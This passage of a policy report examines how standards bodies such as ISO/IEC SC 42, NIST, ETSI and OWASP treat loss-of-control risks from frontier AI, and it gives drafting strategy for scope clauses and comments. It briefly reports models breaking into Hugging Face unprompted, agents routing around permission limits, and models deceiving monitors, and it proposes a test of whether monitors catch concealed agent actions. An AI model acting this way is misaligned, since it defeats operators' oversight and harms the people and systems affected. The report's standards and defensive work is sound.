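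Five of the six projects drew objections, and the UK and the US each objected to four, yet all six went ahead. So it is fairly easy to get a project to a ballot, even when the countries where many leading AI companies are based object.

However, each of the six came to the meeting on a working group's recommendation. The working groups may have dropped weaker ideas earlier, and the resolutions would not show it. For a newcomer, persuading the working group is probably the harder step.

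The proposed editors all came from Asian countries, and the objections all came from the UK, the US, Germany and Australia. The resolutions give no reasons for the objections. They may reflect a geopolitical split, or the objectors may have thought the proposals weak or repetitive, or the committee too busy. The proposal on human-machine teaming met no objection. A companion report on use cases was already under way, which may have convinced people that there was something to standardise.

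A country that objects at the meeting doesn't have to vote no later. Even if all four countries that objected to the project on generative AI output voted against it, they could not have blocked it by themselves. Eight votes in favour would have been enough to approve it, provided five of those eight countries named experts. The resolutions record only the decisions to hold ballots, and SC 42 normally circulates the results only to its members. The resolutions are therefore evidence of how proposals reach a vote, but not of how often they pass.

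The same resolutions contain three ways to get a subject onto SC 42's programme without a new project ballot:

- **A technical report.** SC 42 registered one on data profiles directly, over France's objection. A technical report is informative, so it can describe a risk but can't require anybody to act on it.
- **A preliminary work item.** This lets experts study a subject before anyone proposes a standard on it. SC 42 opened one on methods for processing language, partly to make use of contributions that were "out of scope of current projects".
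- **A change to an existing scope.** SC 42 reworded the scope of a planned standard on logging events in AI systems. It also added a sentence to the scope of a project on lightweight AI systems, excluding the efficiency of training.

SC 42 called both scope changes "clarification". It passed the change on logging unanimously, and only Canada and Germany abstained on the other. The Coalition for Secure AI has much stricter rules for clarifying its charter.

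A technical report on known incidents would be a modest but realistic start for someone worried about loss of control. Later proposers could cite it when they need to show that the problem exists.

### The American project on frontier AI

A national committee can also start a project without asking other countries. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited people to join a project on the risks of the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) is developing the standard as project 594, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI", which will address these risks "across the full risk management lifecycle".

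ANSI doesn't name the proposer. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, endorsed the project in the announcement, saying it would ensure that risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself". This shows that the Forum supports the project, but not that the Forum proposed it. ANSI also gives no timetable, and the "202x" at the end of the project number leaves the publication year open.

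The announcement describes the work but has no scope clause. ANSI writes that frontier systems could pose distinct dangers to the public, "including the potential creation of advanced cybersecurity or biological threats". By the grades used earlier, the description names two forms of misuse and is silent on loss of control.

The omission may not matter much, because "including" introduces examples rather than a complete list. An "advanced cybersecurity threat" also doesn't need a person directing it. OpenAI's models were such a threat to Hugging Face in July, the month after the announcement. In the announcement, Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS committee on AI, mentioned "increasingly autonomous and capable systems" and "emergent risks". Those phrases fit loss of control fairly well, but a quotation in a press notice doesn't set a project's scope.

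The word "unique" in the title could cause more trouble. An opponent could argue for leaving out the risk of an agent deleting the wrong database, because much weaker systems can do that too, so it isn't unique to frontier AI. A model able to deceive its monitors fits the title better, so people who want loss of control in this standard would do well to concentrate on that case.

ANSI invited industry, government, academia and civil society to take part, and anyone interested can write to INCITS. There is no public list of who has joined, but the committee's officers give some idea of who is likely to be influential. An older copy of the committee's page, INCITS's *AI*, lists Israni, who heads CertientAI, as chair, along with a vice chair from Google, a secretary from Accenture and an international representative from Microsoft. But INCITS's 2024 list of participants also includes the tractor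 maker John Deere, the health care provider Kaiser Permanente and the weapons maker Lockheed Martin. Companies like these buy AI systems as well as build them, and may want more from a standard on frontier models than the developers do.

In July 2026 ANSI devoted a session of its annual summit to the project's subject. Meserole was to chair it, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), a report on the day, also lists a speaker from Anthropic. The speakers discussed three problems that the drafters will have to solve:

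- how to use threat models and capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards) where there is no data on past harm
- how general the text must be to stay useful as the technology changes
- how to assess conformity for systems whose makers keep updating them.

The summit's discussion of AI agents came closer to loss of control. Panelists wanted agents to fail safely, and thought that current frameworks don't adequately cover permissions when one agent passes work to another. They favoured a set of coordinated standards built on existing security programmes over a single new framework. This makes sense for ordinary agents, but it could leave loss of control unaddressed if the people writing about frontier models assume that the agent standards will deal with it, while the people writing about agents treat it as a frontier problem.

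The simplest remedy is to ask INCITS for the scope clause and propose an addition before drafting has gone far. A short phrase would be enough, such as "including risks from misuse and from systems that act outside their operators' control".

### From an American standard to SC 42

INCITS's AI committee also prepares the American position in SC 42, so the people who finish the frontier standard could then recommend that the United States propose it internationally. They could attach the American text to Form 4 as a draft and ask SC 42 to register it at a later stage than a project with no draft. The project would still need two-thirds of the votes and experts from five countries. They could also use ISO/IEC's fast-track procedure, which skips the ballot on a new project and puts a finished standard directly to a vote of the national bodies.

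American standards developers often have to declare early whether they plan to submit a standard to international bodies. NIST's procedures for writing American national standards (NIST, 2025) require the public notice of a new project to explain why the project is needed, identify the groups that the standard would directly affect, and state any intention to submit the result to ISO, IEC or JTC 1. If INCITS has published a similar notice for the frontier project, any international plans should appear there.

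In a letter to NIST about a planned standard on testing AI, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommended contributing the draft to the ISO/IEC committee SC 42, so that practices for advanced models would be consistent worldwide. It wanted the new guidance to extend existing ISO/IEC standards rather than replace them.

Other countries may be less willing to support the project. The United States has one vote in SC 42, and delegations whose proposals it opposed in 2024 may be reluctant to help. European members may also prefer to wait to see how the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models works. An American proposal would have a better chance of approval with a co-sponsor.

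Britain is the obvious candidate. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), its AI Security Institute undertook in October to help developers establish practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". The institute is not trying to impose requirements. It warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during the development of AI systems, which is a good argument for a scope that begins before a model's release.

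### NIST's Zero Drafts

Most standards projects start with a committee and an outline. In its Zero Drafts pilot, which began in March 2025 (ANSI, 2025), NIST instead writes a thorough draft first and then looks for a committee. The topics it proposed included documentation, the terminology of AI system designs, and ways to reduce the risks of synthetic content.

NIST collects views on a topic, turns them into a preliminary text, and revises it after further rounds of comment. It then submits the text to a standards body as a proposal. The first of these drafts to appear was on AI documentation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes it as a set of templates for documenting datasets and models consistently, with advice on the difficulties involved. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026, and may still use later ones when it contributes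 to the resulting standard.

The pilot is meant partly to save time, but its first draft took about 16 months to appear and no standards body had yet received it. That time isn't necessarily lost, because a committee may argue less over the basics if it starts from a text that hundreds of people could already criticise. The pilot also opens the work to people who can't afford a committee seat, since commenting on the draft requires only an email.

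The Frontier Model Forum's letter is a good example of how to use the process. NIST had published an outline for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The Forum argued that the outline needed separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models, and compared them with a system that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The X-ray system takes one kind of input and gives a narrow range of answers, so people know what to test. A general-purpose model can do so many things that its developers can't list all its capabilities and risks in advance.

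The letter also proposes an appendix based on the Forum's technical reports. It recommends tests of *marginal risk*, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools, and suggests that specialists such as virologists help design tests in their fields. It discusses biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, but not loss of control. Marginal risk would be an awkward measure for loss of control, because there is no earlier tool to compare with a model that escapes its operator's control.

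The non-profit could write a similar letter. It might ask that the testing standard include a method of checking whether monitors detect an agent's forbidden actions, and that the documentation templates include a field where developers report the results. NIST has recently turned from safety towards measurement, so it would probably welcome these requests more than a general appeal about catastrophic risk.

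The body that receives a Zero Draft decides whether to take it up as a project. SC 42 would normally decide by the ballot described above. NIST picks the topics and writes the first version of the scope, so a risk that NIST leaves out may never come before the committee.

### Two scopes for a loss-of-control project

Someone who wants SC 42 to cover loss of control has to decide how much to ask for. A broad scope might read:

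> This document provides requirements and guidance for managing the risk that an AI system acts outside the limits set by its operator, in ways the operator cannot readily stop or correct. It covers prevention, detection, response and recovery throughout the system's life cycle, including development and internal use. It applies whether or not an attacker contributes to the event.

This covers everything the advocates want, and the last two sentences close the gaps that left the Hugging Face break-in outside the scope of so many documents. National bodies would also raise almost all of their usual objections to it.

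Several countries would say that ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 already deal with managing AI risks. The proposers could answer as the generative AI proposal did, by accepting that existing standards cover the process and claiming only the specifics. SC 27's supporters would see an overlap with security, since containing an agent uses many of the same controls as keeping out an intruder. An agreement to refer to ISO/IEC 27090 might satisfy them.

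The objection that the subject isn't ready is harder to answer. There is no settled way to show that a developer could regain control of a very capable model, and a committee might spend years arguing about what "readily" means. Some delegations would add that governments should decide how much risk of this kind to accept.

A narrow scope might read:

> This document specifies a method for testing whether monitoring detects unauthorized actions by an AI agent, including actions the tester has instructed the agent to conceal. It covers the choice of actions, the test environment, the measurement of detection rates and the reporting of results. It applies to agents that can run software or operate other systems, both before release and in internal use. It does not specify acceptable detection rates.

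The proposal would be difficult to call a matter for governments, because it sets no level of acceptable risk. Like the text suggested for the Coalition for Secure AI, it treats the risk as one to be handled with ordinary security controls. The argument that it duplicates the general standards on AI risk is also weaker, because the proposers can point to a specific test that those standards lack.

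Opponents could still say that the project belongs elsewhere. In October 2024 SC 42 set up a series of specifications on testing AI, ISO/IEC TS 42119, and it might prefer to make the project a new part of that series. The proposers should agree to this as long as the scope stays the same. Others would say the method is immature. A technical specification would then be a reasonable compromise, because ISO and IEC use that type of document for subjects still under development.

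The more serious criticism would come from people who share the non-profit's concerns. A company could follow the method, find that its monitor misses half of the forbidden actions, report this accurately, and still conform. An agent told to hide its actions may behave differently from one that hides them unprompted, so a good result would be only partly reassuring. The document would also contain nothing about stopping an agent once a monitor had caught it.

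Even so, the narrow version is the better choice for a ballot. It requires less of countries that have doubts, so they are more likely to abstain, and the experts it needs already test software. Meanwhile, the broad version could go to SC 42 as a preliminary work item. That would give the experts who joined time to agree on definitions, and the non-profit could find out which countries might support a larger project before putting it to a ballot.

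## Keeping a risk in the text through drafting and approval

A successful ballot puts a risk in a project's scope, but the risk can still be dropped from the text before publication. Experts and national bodies may spend three years rewriting the text, mostly out of public view. Anyone who wants to protect a clause needs to know when the text can still change and how to recognize that a risk has been dropped.

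### From working draft to publication

ISO/IEC set these times for the stages that follow a ballot on a new project:

| Stage | Who comments or votes | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Working draft | Experts in the working group | Until they reach consensus |
| Committee draft | Members of the committee, who comment | 8 weeks, or up to 16 |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies, which vote and comment | 12 weeks, then up to 12 more for a report on the comments |
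| Final draft | All national bodies, which vote | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office | Within 6 weeks |

A project that has not reached the final-draft stage after 36 months is cancelled automatically, unless the committee gets its one extension of up to a year. If the members can't agree in time, they can publish a technical specification instead.

The working draft is usually the easiest stage at which to add a risk, because only the experts have to agree and much of the text is still unwritten. Widening the project's scope is harder because it needs the approval of two-thirds of the participating members (P-members) voting. Narrowing the scope would presumably need only a simple majority, since ISO/IEC set no two-thirds threshold for it unless it counts as a significant technical change. In the Coalition for Secure AI, narrowing the charter requires a two-thirds majority.

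National bodies are supposed to make most of their comments on the committee draft. The chair can skip this stage to save time, although ISO/IEC advise against it where it could damage consensus. Agreeing to skip it is risky for supporters of a disputed clause, because they may need that round of comments to repair the text.

An enquiry draft passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count. If all 45 of SC 42's P-members voted yes or no and no other country voted, 12 votes against would block the draft, even with 33 (73%) in favour. Blocking the original proposal would have taken 16. An enquiry draft is therefore easier to block than a new project, but few countries are likely to reject a whole document over one clause.

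ISO/IEC allow no technical changes at the final vote, and they file any comments as "noted for future consideration" at the standard's next review. An enquiry draft that passes without needing technical changes skips the final vote and goes straight to publication.

### How a comment is filed and settled

Most people comment through their national body. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a British page for comments on an AI security standard, offers a template to fill in and email. The national committee then decides what to submit as the country's position. Organisations with a committee-level liaison can comment directly to the international committee, which must treat their comments the same way as those from national bodies.

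A useful comment identifies the clause, gives the reason for the change and supplies the exact new wording. A comment that the draft "should say more about loss of control" leaves the editor to write the text, and an editor with hundreds of comments may well decline to do so.

Committees have to respond to every comment, but they don't have to accept any. After the enquiry vote, the secretariat prepares a report that lists each comment with the secretariat's observation on it, and the central office sends this report to the national bodies. The working group normally goes through the comments at a meeting and revises the text.

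A national body can't make its yes vote conditional on a change. If it finds the draft unacceptable, it has to vote no and give technical reasons, and the committee must then make "every attempt" to resolve the objection. A national body that cares a great deal about a clause may therefore get more attention by voting no than by voting yes and requesting a change.

Before the enquiry vote, the chair decides whether there is consensus, which can depend on whether opposition is "sustained". Suppose a draft requires operators to contain an agent's unauthorised actions whether or not an attacker is involved, and experts from two AI developers keep arguing at minuted meetings for limiting the clause to attacks. The chair then has to decide whether the two companies are an important part of the interests concerned. Two companies out of forty might not qualify, but if they are the only frontier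 developers taking part and the clause would mostly bind them, the chair could reasonably decide that they do.

The same test applies when the non-profit opposes a deletion. It should object at a meeting, make sure the minutes record the objection, and explain whose interests it represents. Support from two P-members would also help, because if the secretariat proposes to move a committee draft forward without a meeting, they can force one by disagreeing within eight weeks. Once a ballot begins, sustained opposition no longer matters and only the votes count.

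### Signs that a risk is being lost

People rarely have to argue that a risk is unimportant to get it out of a standard. They can do it with changes that look like tidying:

- They narrow a definition or the scope. "Failure" becomes "attack", or a phrase such as "caused by an adversary" appears.
- They turn a requirement into a recommendation, by changing "shall" to "should".
- They move the matter to informative text, such as an annex, a note or a separate guide.
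- They leave it to another body. The text may refer to that body's work, but often the clause just disappears and only the reply to a comment explains why.

ISO/IEC committees don't publish their working documents, so outsiders usually see only the scope and the finished text. The history of ETSI's EN 304 223 is easier to follow because the British government published its reasons for many of the changes.

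### From a British code to a European Standard

*AI cyber security*, a collection of UK government policy documents, traces the work to guidelines on developing AI systems securely, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in 2023 with the US agency CISA and other governments' agencies. In May 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed a voluntary code of practice with 12 principles, which it wanted to turn into a global standard.

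The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* already had a narrow scope. It focused on security risks *to* AI and left out both safety and the security risks that stem *from* AI. It covered protecting frontier models, but not the harm they might do to others.

DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of those who answered the question about the plan, 80% supported it. Half of the 100 people who answered another question wanted more principles or provisions. DSIT wrote that a significant amount of this feedback concerned ethics, bias, safety and similar subjects. It rejected those suggestions as out of scope because other parts of the department dealt with those subjects.

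On safety, DSIT pointed to the Online Safety Act, planned binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, and the AI Safety Institute. It said the institute's research included cyber misuse and the capacity of AI systems to "act autonomously and evade human oversight". DSIT was leaving a risk to another body. That was a reasonable way to divide work within a government, but the institute did research and testing and didn't write requirements, and the binding rules were still only a commitment.

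DSIT made several other changes before it published the final code in January 2025:

- It changed a requirement that operators be able to restore a "known good state" of the system from "shall" to "should". This matters for loss of control, since an operator may need to undo what an agent has done.
- It moved a provision on threat modelling into a separate implementation guide, to keep the code from being too prescriptive.
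- It cut four provisions on testing down to two. Some respondents had found them too detailed, and DSIT noted that there was no agreed international framework for red-teaming.
- It added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models at the end of their life.

Other changes made the text stricter. DSIT turned recommendations on user guidance and cryptographic hashes, which let people check that a model component is authentic, into requirements. It also replaced the word "safety" with "security" in one provision. This probably didn't weaken the coverage of AI safety, because the corresponding provision in ETSI's standard is about keeping data secure.

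DSIT chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. On 15 April 2025, less than 11 weeks after the code came out, ETSI completed a technical specification based on it, with the same 13 principles. National delegations then voted on the European Standard in a three-month approval procedure, and ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December, the day the procedure ended. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

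The two ETSI versions differ most clearly in their references. The April specification listed 21 outside documents as normative, meaning that users needed them to apply the specification. They included NIST's AI risk management framework, the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. The December standard has no normative references and lists all 21 documents as informative and "not required for conformance".

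Formally, this moved several documents about frontier risks out of the binding part of the standard. The practical loss is probably small, because ETSI lists the documents at the start of each principle as useful reading, and it would have been hard to say what a company had to do to conform to OpenAI's internal policy. But people can no longer use the standard's references to bring frontier risks into it.

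One requirement may also have become weaker at ETSI. DSIT wrote that it had strengthened the code's provision 3.4 to a "shall". From its number and the provisions around it, that provision appears to match ETSI's provision on continuously monitoring and reviewing infrastructure, which uses "should". Either DSIT misdescribed its own code or the wording changed later.

National delegations voted on the standard at ETSI in late 2025, months after the question of safety had been settled. DSIT, the original sponsor, had ruled safety out, and the vote was a poor opportunity to add it. Someone who wanted the standard to cover loss of control needed to make the case to DSIT in the summer of 2024 or earlier.

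### The narrower scope of ISO/IEC 27090

The scope of ISO/IEC 27090, on threats to AI systems, narrowed during drafting. The committee draft, on which ISO/IEC took comments until March 2024, addressed "security threats and failures" in AI systems. The enquiry draft from ISO/IEC (2025) used the same phrase. By March 2026, when ISO/IEC registered the final draft, the phrase had become "security threats and compromises specific to" AI systems. ISO/IEC (2026) kept this wording in the standard it published on 14 October.

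A failure can happen without an attacker, but security specialists usually use "compromise" for something an attacker does. The change from "failure" to "compromise" therefore weakens the argument that the standard covers an agent that oversteps by itself. The words "specific to" also narrow the scope by leaving ordinary computer security to other standards. The German title of the final draft from ISO/IEC (2026) still contains *Fehlern* (failures or errors), apparently because the translation had not been updated.

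It is less clear that the committee removed any guidance. The old title mentioned only threats, and the drafters may just have corrected a scope that was broader than the text. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a commentary by an information security firm, describes at least a dozen threats in the published text, all of them deliberate attacks. According to IsecT, the standard largely disregards accidents, design flaws and insiders. IsecT also says that the standard concentrates on threats to an AI system's owner, leaves out threats to other people from someone misusing the system, and excludes attacks by AI systems on other AI systems.

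Even if no clause disappeared, supporters of a wider standard lost a basis for proposing new text when "failures" was removed from the scope. Before that, an expert could cite the word when proposing text on agents that malfunction. At the next revision, an expert who proposes such text will first have to reopen the scope.

There is no equally good public example of a risk moving from the body of an AI standard into an informative annex. ISO/IEC 27090 has an annex on AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, but outsiders would need the earlier drafts to tell whether that material began in the body. The British provision on threat modelling is the nearest documented case, although it moved into a guide rather than an annex.

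### How outside text enters a standard

A committee can also use text that someone else has written. OWASP supplied such text on a large scale through its AI Exchange, a free online guide to AI security. Rob van der Veer, a Dutch software specialist, started the guide in 2022 and recruited experts from around the world to work on it.

At first, the guide reached the committees only through van der Veer, who represented the Netherlands in the JTC 21 working group on AI security. That group writes a security standard for the EU's AI Act and works with ISO/IEC on 27090. In *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, van der Veer (2024) told OWASP's board that some participants had not always taken OWASP seriously because it was not an official standards body.

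OWASP applied for liaison status with CEN-CENELEC in January 2024, and the European countries approved it in a six-week vote. The fee was about $700 a year for each working group. In return, OWASP could read the group's documents, contribute text and attend its meetings. Van der Veer thought the main gain was that OWASP's material would now count as input from an official liaison, and that others could take over if he was unavailable.

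Copyright did not prevent committees from using material from the OWASP AI Exchange. ISO and IEC own the copyright in their drafts and standards, and they expect contributors to let them copy and circulate original material, often without a written agreement. OWASP lets anyone use the AI Exchange without permission or credit.

OWASP's *AI Security Overview* says OWASP contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and 50 to the European standard, and that the EU member states elected van der Veer co-editor of the latter. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) reported that the European text had gone out for consultation in February 2025. OWASP's *AI Exchange* home page still described that text as a draft in November 2026 and claimed that the project had "shaped" both standards.

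These figures come from OWASP itself and count the pages it contributed, not how many the committee kept. According to IsecT, 27090 gives about a page of advice for each threat, so the committee probably condensed much of the material. Still, OWASP clearly had more influence than a small organisation could expect from comments alone. It brought organised text on a subject for which, by van der Veer's account, the committee needed outside experts.

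Contributors also bring their own limits. The AI Exchange concentrates on threats to AI-specific assets such as models and training data, and the final scope of 27090 has a similar restriction, though nothing shows that one led to the other. A committee that starts from a guide about attacks will have plenty of material on attacks, but someone else will have to write the part about agents that go wrong without being attacked. The Exchange offers a starting point in its advice on agents, which notes that a model's own errors, as well as prompt injection, can change the commands an agent issues. It recommends limiting the damage an agent can do and keeping access control outside the model.

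Countries can also submit their own text. Singapore has put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed standard on testing generative AI by benchmarking and red-teaming. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that SC 42 considered it at an April meeting in Singapore attended by more than 250 experts and over 35 national bodies. The proposal builds on a testing toolkit and a starter kit from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singaporean government agency that co-hosted the meeting.

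IDM reports only that Singapore proposed the standard and that it builds on Singaporean work. The published drafting history doesn't show how much of the wording came from Singapore or how much other countries changed. Having a tested method ready must still have helped, since other countries could look at something that people already used.

Britain cut back its testing provisions partly because, as DSIT found, there was no agreed framework for red-teaming. ISO/IEC 42119-8 might also provide one. The standard is a natural place for the non-profit to put a test of whether monitors detect an agent's hidden actions. An expert in the working group could propose the test as a few paragraphs on red-teaming agents, without starting a separate project.

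### A worked comment

Suppose the non-profit, now a member of ETSI, wants the next version of EN 304 223 to cover agents that overstep their limits with no attacker involved. It would do better to amend the provision on analysing threats than the more obvious one on withstanding attacks and failures. Operators already have to apply controls to the risks that their analysis identifies, so adding this risk to the analysis would also require them to apply controls to it.

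| Part of the comment | Text |
|---|---|
| Clause | Provision 5.1.3-1 |
| Type | Technical |
| Proposed change | After the first sentence, add: "This analysis shall include actions by an AI system that exceed the permissions or instructions given to it, including actions that affect other systems, whether or not an attacker caused them." |
| Reason | The standard already covers unexpected inputs and AI system failure (5.1.2-2) and limits an AI system's permissions on other systems (5.1.2-6). It does not require anyone to identify what an agent might do beyond those permissions. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems although nobody had directed them to attack that company. The change requires no new type of control. |

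The reason does not include the words "safety" or "loss of control", which would invite the reply DSIT gave in 2025. It is based on provisions ETSI's members have already accepted and on an incident any security specialist would recognise as a break-in.

Some members will object that the standard protects AI systems, not the people those systems might harm. The non-profit can answer that 5.1.2-6 already deals with permissions on external systems. Others will worry about the cost. Operators may still consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when they choose controls, which offers these members some reassurance but is also the comment's main weakness. It is also unclear whether a developer running an internal test counts as an operator. The non-profit could propose a separate change to the definition of "operator" so that a dispute about testing doesn't block this change.

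Members will probably bargain over the sentence. They may offer to accept it if "shall" becomes "should", or to keep "shall" if "whether or not an attacker caused them" is deleted as unnecessary. If the non-profit has to choose, it should keep the phrase and accept the weaker verb. A later revision can restore "shall" by changing one word, but without the phrase, readers could think the sentence covers only hijacked agents.

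## Do these processes exclude frontier and loss-of-control risks?

Of the seven security documents compared earlier, only an unfinished IEEE draft and OWASP's list of advice named the risk of a model evading oversight. Gaps in these documents don't show that the standards process excludes frontier and loss-of-control risks, and the gaps differ in kind.

### Five ways to leave out a risk

| Form of omission | Example | What would help |
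|---|---|---|
| Exclusion by name | The Coalition for Secure AI's charter leaves out malware generation | A new scope, or a different body |
| Silence | ETSI's baseline standard doesn't mention models that deceive their monitors | A proposal for new text |
| Delay | The American project on frontier AI risks has no publication date | Interim guidance or a technical specification |
| Leaving it to each organisation | ETSI lets operators weigh controls against their own tolerance for risk | A minimum that applies to everyone |
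| Coverage under another name | Limits on permissions restrain a faulty agent as well as a hijacked one | A sentence that gives the second reason |

Exclusion is easiest to prove when the published text names the excluded risk. If the text doesn't mention a risk, readers can't tell whether the committee rejected it or never thought of it.

People who mistake one form of exclusion for another can waste much effort. If a standard already limits agents' permissions, a standards body may reply to a request for a new standard on runaway agents by saying that the subject is covered. It would be easier to get a short addition explaining that the limits also guard against the agent itself. Where a standard lets each company choose its controls, naming the risk achieves little, because a company can record it and then decide to tolerate it.

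### What NIST asked about AI agents

In January 2026, NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents, and it included risks that involve no attacker. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) described three groups of risk. Two were attacks on models and backdoors planted in them. The third was that "uncompromised models" might still threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of systems, for example by pursuing "misaligned objectives" or by satisfying the letter of a goal in a way its author didn't want. In its announcement, NIST also wrote that models may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

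NIST invited comments on part of what people mean by loss of control. It also asked about agents that companies use internally and about ways to undo an agent's unwanted actions. However, it wanted comments on these topics only where they concerned threats to security. It explicitly excluded feedback on people misusing agents to carry out cyberattacks, but it has separate draft guidance on misuse.

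NIST had received more than 80 substantive comments by March. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed them in *Securing AI Agent Systems* for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. The consensus among commenters was that prompt injection is the biggest threat. They most often recommended giving agents minimal permissions, isolating them and monitoring them as they run. Their most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of writing a new one. The review's ten main takeaways directly mention harm without an attacker only in a remark about definitions. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that its definition of a security incident doesn't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

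In NIST's own summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) similarly report wide agreement that agents pose new threats and that cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting.

The companies that build frontier models could have said the most about the third group of risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) puts "rogue action" first among its four main concerns and defines it as unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour. This definition covers misaligned models, but the Forum discusses prompt injection as a core driver of the risk and never mentions misaligned objectives.

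Inviting comments on the subject was therefore not enough to make it prominent. Commenters may have had an innocent reason to focus on prompt injection, which is an unsolved problem that attackers can exploit today. The comment period closed four months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the same question might get different answers now.

### Security starts from an attacker

NIST's earlier documents may help explain the response. In its comment, Anthropic (2026) went through several of them and found the same assumption throughout, that harm comes either from an outside attacker or from a person who misuses the system on purpose:

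- The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning leaves out failures that result from design flaws.
- The draft guidance on misuse states in a footnote that it doesn't cover accidental harm to public safety.
- The guidance on secure development stops before deployment and operation.
- The guidance on responding to incidents gives seven examples, each of which begins with "an attacker".

Anthropic accepts that each of these limits was reasonable by itself, but together they leave out cases where an agent works properly, stays within its permissions and still does harm. In one of the company's examples, an agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In another, an agent barred from the personnel system works out people's salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read. NIST's definition of an incident, which comes from US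 law, centres on events "without lawful authority", but in both examples the user had given the agent its authority.

The most telling example on Anthropic's list is NIST's profile for generative AI. The April 2024 draft named misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems as risks. In the final version that July, the same category covered only matters such as over-reliance and emotional entanglement. Anthropic doesn't say why NIST removed the wording on loss of control. ISO/IEC 27090 similarly dropped the word "failures" from its scope.

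This proposed cause has the best evidence, since anyone can check the documents. However, the list comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people describe such cases. It writes that "nothing malfunctioned" in a case where an agent revealed someone's salary, a description that probably suits the agent's developer better than the person affected. The list also counts against the explanation based on companies' votes. Companies comment on NIST's drafts, but NIST is a government agency that writes its own guidance, so their votes can't have produced this pattern.

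### Standards older than frontier models

General standards on risk management don't assume an attacker, so loss of control should fit their scope more easily. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an Oxford-led group (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared them with the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, chosen because they were among the most established. These frameworks are published policies on how a company will detect and respond to severe risks from its most capable models. The standards documents were mainly ISO 31000, which suits any organisation; ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI; and a guide on writing safety into standards.

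The companies' frameworks are more concrete. They name particular risks, such as help with biological weapons, and set capability thresholds for them. Under some frameworks, the company runs a quick test first and a fuller one only if there are warning signs. Under some, it tests a model together with the tools its users will probably attach to it. The frameworks also contain safeguards that AI risk standards rarely mention, such as releasing a model in stages. Some have procedures for reporting serious incidents, which the two ISO standards and the safety guide don't explicitly address.

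The standards explain better than the companies do why a given amount of risk is acceptable. They define risk in terms of the severity and likelihood of harm, and require organisations to look for risks beyond a fixed list. They also call for organisations to check that their safeguards work, assess the remaining risk and provide enough staff and money. The companies leave much of this unstated. In aviation, the accepted rate is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, whereas the AI frameworks mostly describe a scenario to avoid.

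Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the standards "were not designed with frontier AI in mind" and are revised too slowly to keep up. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and IEC's reviews can be three to twelve years apart. They compared what the two sides have written, not what companies do, and they acknowledge that companies may do some of the missing analysis in private.

For loss of control, how the two sides choose risks matters more than the dates. ISO's standards set out a procedure for finding risks but don't specify which risks to find. Two companies could both follow ISO/IEC 23894, with one identifying loss of control and acting on it while the other overlooks it. The standard doesn't exclude the risk, but it leaves each organisation to identify it.

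Slow revision also explains old texts better than new ones. Frontier models were already familiar when ISO/IEC narrowed the scope of 27090.

### Risks that are hard to measure

According to a comparison by Ziosi and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 framework covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Requiring risks to be measurable is sensible for a company that wants to act on test results, but it can also exclude a serious risk because nobody yet knows how to test for it.

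A larger study followed in April 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the unsolved problems at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. Risk analysis normally combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. Frontier AI developers mostly test capabilities instead, which shows what a model can do but not how likely the harm is.

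The tests can underestimate a model's abilities if testers give it less computing power or worse tools than its users will have, and small changes in a prompt's wording can alter the results. A very capable model might also undermine the test. Many safeguards are too new to have a track record, and databases of past incidents can't include events that have never happened. A committee that wanted to set a numerical limit on loss-of-control risk would therefore have very little evidence to base it on.

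Still, weak measurement is probably not the main reason for gaps in scope. Ziosi and colleagues sort their open problems into three types: a lack of scientific consensus, a poor fit with established risk management, and a failure to apply what people already agree on. Of the ten problems they list under planning, the stage at which an organisation sets its scope, five are of the second type, five are of the third, and none are of the first. At the stage of analysing internal test results, two of the three problems are a lack of scientific consensus. The paper concerns an organisation's scope rather than a standard's, and the sorting is a matter of judgment, so this only suggests that immature science is a better excuse for a vague test than for leaving a risk out of scope.

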